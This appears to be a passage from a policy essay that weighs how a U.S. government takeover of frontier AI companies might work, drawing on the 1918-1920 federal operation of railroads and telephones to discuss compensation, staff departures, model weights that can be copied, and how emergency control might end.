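Applied literally, the Federal Control Act's averaging formula would require the owners to pay the government $14.5 billion a year for taking their company. Congress would presumably set the payment at zero, but that would hardly be just compensation for a company that investors valued at $852 billion. The act let the president agree on a different sum when the average was "plainly inequitable". This provision was an exception for the railroads, but the government might have to use it routinely for young AI companies.

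Burleson's contract with Bell would not help much either. It covered Bell's interest payments and usual dividends, so under the same terms a growing company that paid no dividends would have only its interest payments covered.

The government could instead pay a return on the company's market value. At 5.5 percent, the rate Congress chose for the railroads in 1920, the payment would be:

*5.5% × $852 billion ≈ $46.9 billion a year*

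This is more than the company's revenue, which would be $40 billion a year at $10 billion a quarter. The government would also take on the operating loss, bringing the total cost to roughly $90 billion a year. It could cut that cost by training fewer new models, but customers would leave as the old ones fell behind.

OpenAI's $852 billion valuation is also a weak basis for payment. It comes from a funding round in which investors bought only part of the company, and much of it reflects hopes for future profits. The value could also change very quickly in an emergency, since a serious accident might make the company nearly worthless and a breakthrough might double its price. Congress would have to decide which day's value to use and whether to ignore any drop its own threats had caused.

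Another approach would be to pay for what the owners had invested, as Plumb proposed for the railroads. This would avoid paying for profits the owners only hoped to make, but it would lead to disputes over depreciation. Suppose a company spent $10 billion training a model and the government took it six months later. If the model had a useful life of twelve months, half its value would be left, or $5 billion. If its useful life was nine months, a third would be left, or $3.3 billion. A three-month disagreement could therefore change the payment by a third, whereas Bell and its critics differed over depreciation by less than two percentage points a year.

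Congress would not have to settle the exact compensation before taking control. In 1918 a telephone company that rejected Burleson's offer could take three-quarters of it and sue for the rest. A similar rule would let the government act quickly without leaving the owners unpaid for years. But Congress would need to decide beforehand how to measure value, because the railroad formula would set the payment at zero and the owners would receive nothing in the meantime.

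The expense of a takeover might lead officials to choose restrictions instead. Courts normally require payment when the government takes possession of property, but much less often when it limits how the owner can use it. A government that blocked the release of a model might owe nothing, even if the company lost billions in sales. This is one reason to expect soft nationalization, and for companies to worry about it.

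### Workers, users and states

McAdoo won railroad workers' support largely by raising their pay. A federal takeover of AI companies could easily start by making employees poorer, since many receive part of their pay in shares. Schneier and Sanders would bring salaries into line with civil service pay and let dissatisfied employees leave. That might be fair to taxpayers, but it would drive away some of the people the government most needed.

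The government could not easily make AI researchers stay at a company it had taken over. Title I of the Defense Production Act excludes "contracts of employment", so a president could order a company to do work but could not use the Act to order a researcher to do it. Railroad workers were free to quit too, but the government ran nearly every other railroad and paid on the same scale. AI researchers could join an American company that the government had not taken over, or move abroad.

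If an AI company's researchers left, its service would not stop immediately. A railroad needs crews every day, whereas a finished model can keep answering questions with a much smaller staff. Later, models would be weaker and repairs slower. Even if the government wanted to stop the research, their leaving might not help, because they could continue the same work elsewhere.

Telephone users turned against federal operation when their bills rose and they got little in return. AI users might react the same way to higher prices or to losing access to a favorite model. They would have alternatives that telephone subscribers in 1919 mostly lacked. Free models are only a few months behind the best ones, and some run on a personal computer. A takeover of the leading companies might therefore drive users to systems the government did not control.

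Federal control could also affect what people can read. The telegraph companies at first refused to send an article critical of Burleson, which shows how cautious managers might censor for the government even without an order. The risk is greater with AI, because whoever runs a model can change how it answers millions of questions without users noticing.

States would probably resist a takeover and lose in court, as they did in 1919. They could still cause delays, as when ten states won injunctions against Burleson's rates, partly because Congress had preserved their "lawful police regulations" without defining them. A new law could avoid some of these delays by listing the state rules that would still apply. The government would also need the states' cooperation, since state officials regulate much of the electricity and land that data centers use.

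### Property that ages and can be copied

The government had to return the railroads in roughly the condition in which it found them. Their condition was hard to measure, but the government could meet this requirement because a line built in 1910 was still useful in 1920. An AI model returned after twenty-six months, the length of federal railroad operation, would be obsolete. To return an up-to-date business, the government would have to include the newer models it had paid to develop, and Congress would have to decide whether the owners should pay for them. A reasonable starting point would be the approach used for the railroads, which kept their wartime improvements and owed the government for the cost.

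Returning an AI model to its owner would raise a problem that McAdoo and Burleson did not face. A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone who obtains them can copy them perfectly. When the railroads went back to their companies on 1 March 1920, everyone could see who was running the trains. If the government gave back a model, the company could not easily verify that officials had kept no copy. A court that ruled a seizure illegal, as the Supreme Court did in *Youngstown*, would find it hard to undo for the same reason.

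Copying could also make a takeover unnecessary. The military can run one copy of a model while the company sells access to another, whereas two railroads cannot both have exclusive use of a track. The Pentagon already had nearly this arrangement with Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used its models and had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions. If a government mainly wants to use a model, buying or compelling access would be cheaper than running the company. To keep others from using the model, the government would need much wider control, and even that would fail if someone had already stolen the weights.

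### Control that ends too soon or never ends

Congress tied wartime control of the railroads and telephone lines to a peace treaty. The treaty took years longer than expected, but people could recognize the end of the fighting. An AI emergency may have no such recognizable end. The Cairo Review lists several events that might increase government control, including a model with dangerous new abilities and a Chinese breakthrough. It is much harder to name an event that would show the danger was over. Passing a safety test might justify returning one model to its owner, but the next model could be dangerous.

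Control could therefore end while the danger remained. Companies and investors would want their property back, and any losses or unpopular restrictions would give Congress reasons to agree, as they did in 1919. Returning a dangerous AI system early might do irreversible harm, whereas the early return of the railroads cost them and their customers money.

Control could also end by accident. The Defense Production Act has lapsed twice in the past forty years, most recently in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. During a lapse, federal agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, although work under existing ones can generally continue, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. A short gap may not matter much for military supplies, but could matter a great deal if the government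 were using the Act to hold back an AI model.

The Act's history also gives reason to fear that emergency control will become permanent. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950 and has expanded its definition of national defense to include emergency preparedness, critical infrastructure and homeland security. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) argues that a wartime law has become a general tool for presidents to intervene in the economy. But Congress let the power to requisition property expire after three years. Similarly, the government stopped running the railroads in 1920, while regulators gained lasting new powers. These two cases suggest that Congress is more likely to give up a full takeover than the milder controls that accompany it.

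A short fixed term with a vote on each renewal would make endless control less likely, but it could force a hasty return. If Congress had given McAdoo one year, his authority would have run out in December 1918, the same month he asked for five more years. Congress needed another fourteen months to write a law for the railroads' return. Without an extension, the companies would have taken back their lines with wartime wages to pay and no agreement on rates.

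Ending federal operation before federal regulation could reduce the danger of an early return. The Transportation Act of 1920 did this when it returned the railroads and strengthened the Interstate Commerce Commission. For AI, a regulator could keep the power to inspect and block dangerous models after the companies went back to their owners. That power might last too long, so Congress would need to specify what evidence justified its use and let the companies challenge it in court. Such limits can be weak. A pending House bill, for example, would restrict Title I to declared emergencies, but the president could declare a national emergency himself, much as Wilson could decide for himself in 1918 that he needed the telephones.

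Government shareholdings could last longer than government operation or regulation, because shares do not expire. The Navy likewise kept the coastal radio stations it bought during the First World War. A 5 percent stake would give the government far less control than McAdoo had over the railroads, but the government would keep it until Congress or the president decided to sell.

Congress could end federal operation in 1920 partly because controlling the railroads gave Wilson little power over his opponents. A government with sole control of the most capable AI could use it to watch its critics, and mass surveillance was one of the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow. An expiry date on that control would protect people only if legislators and judges could still enforce it.
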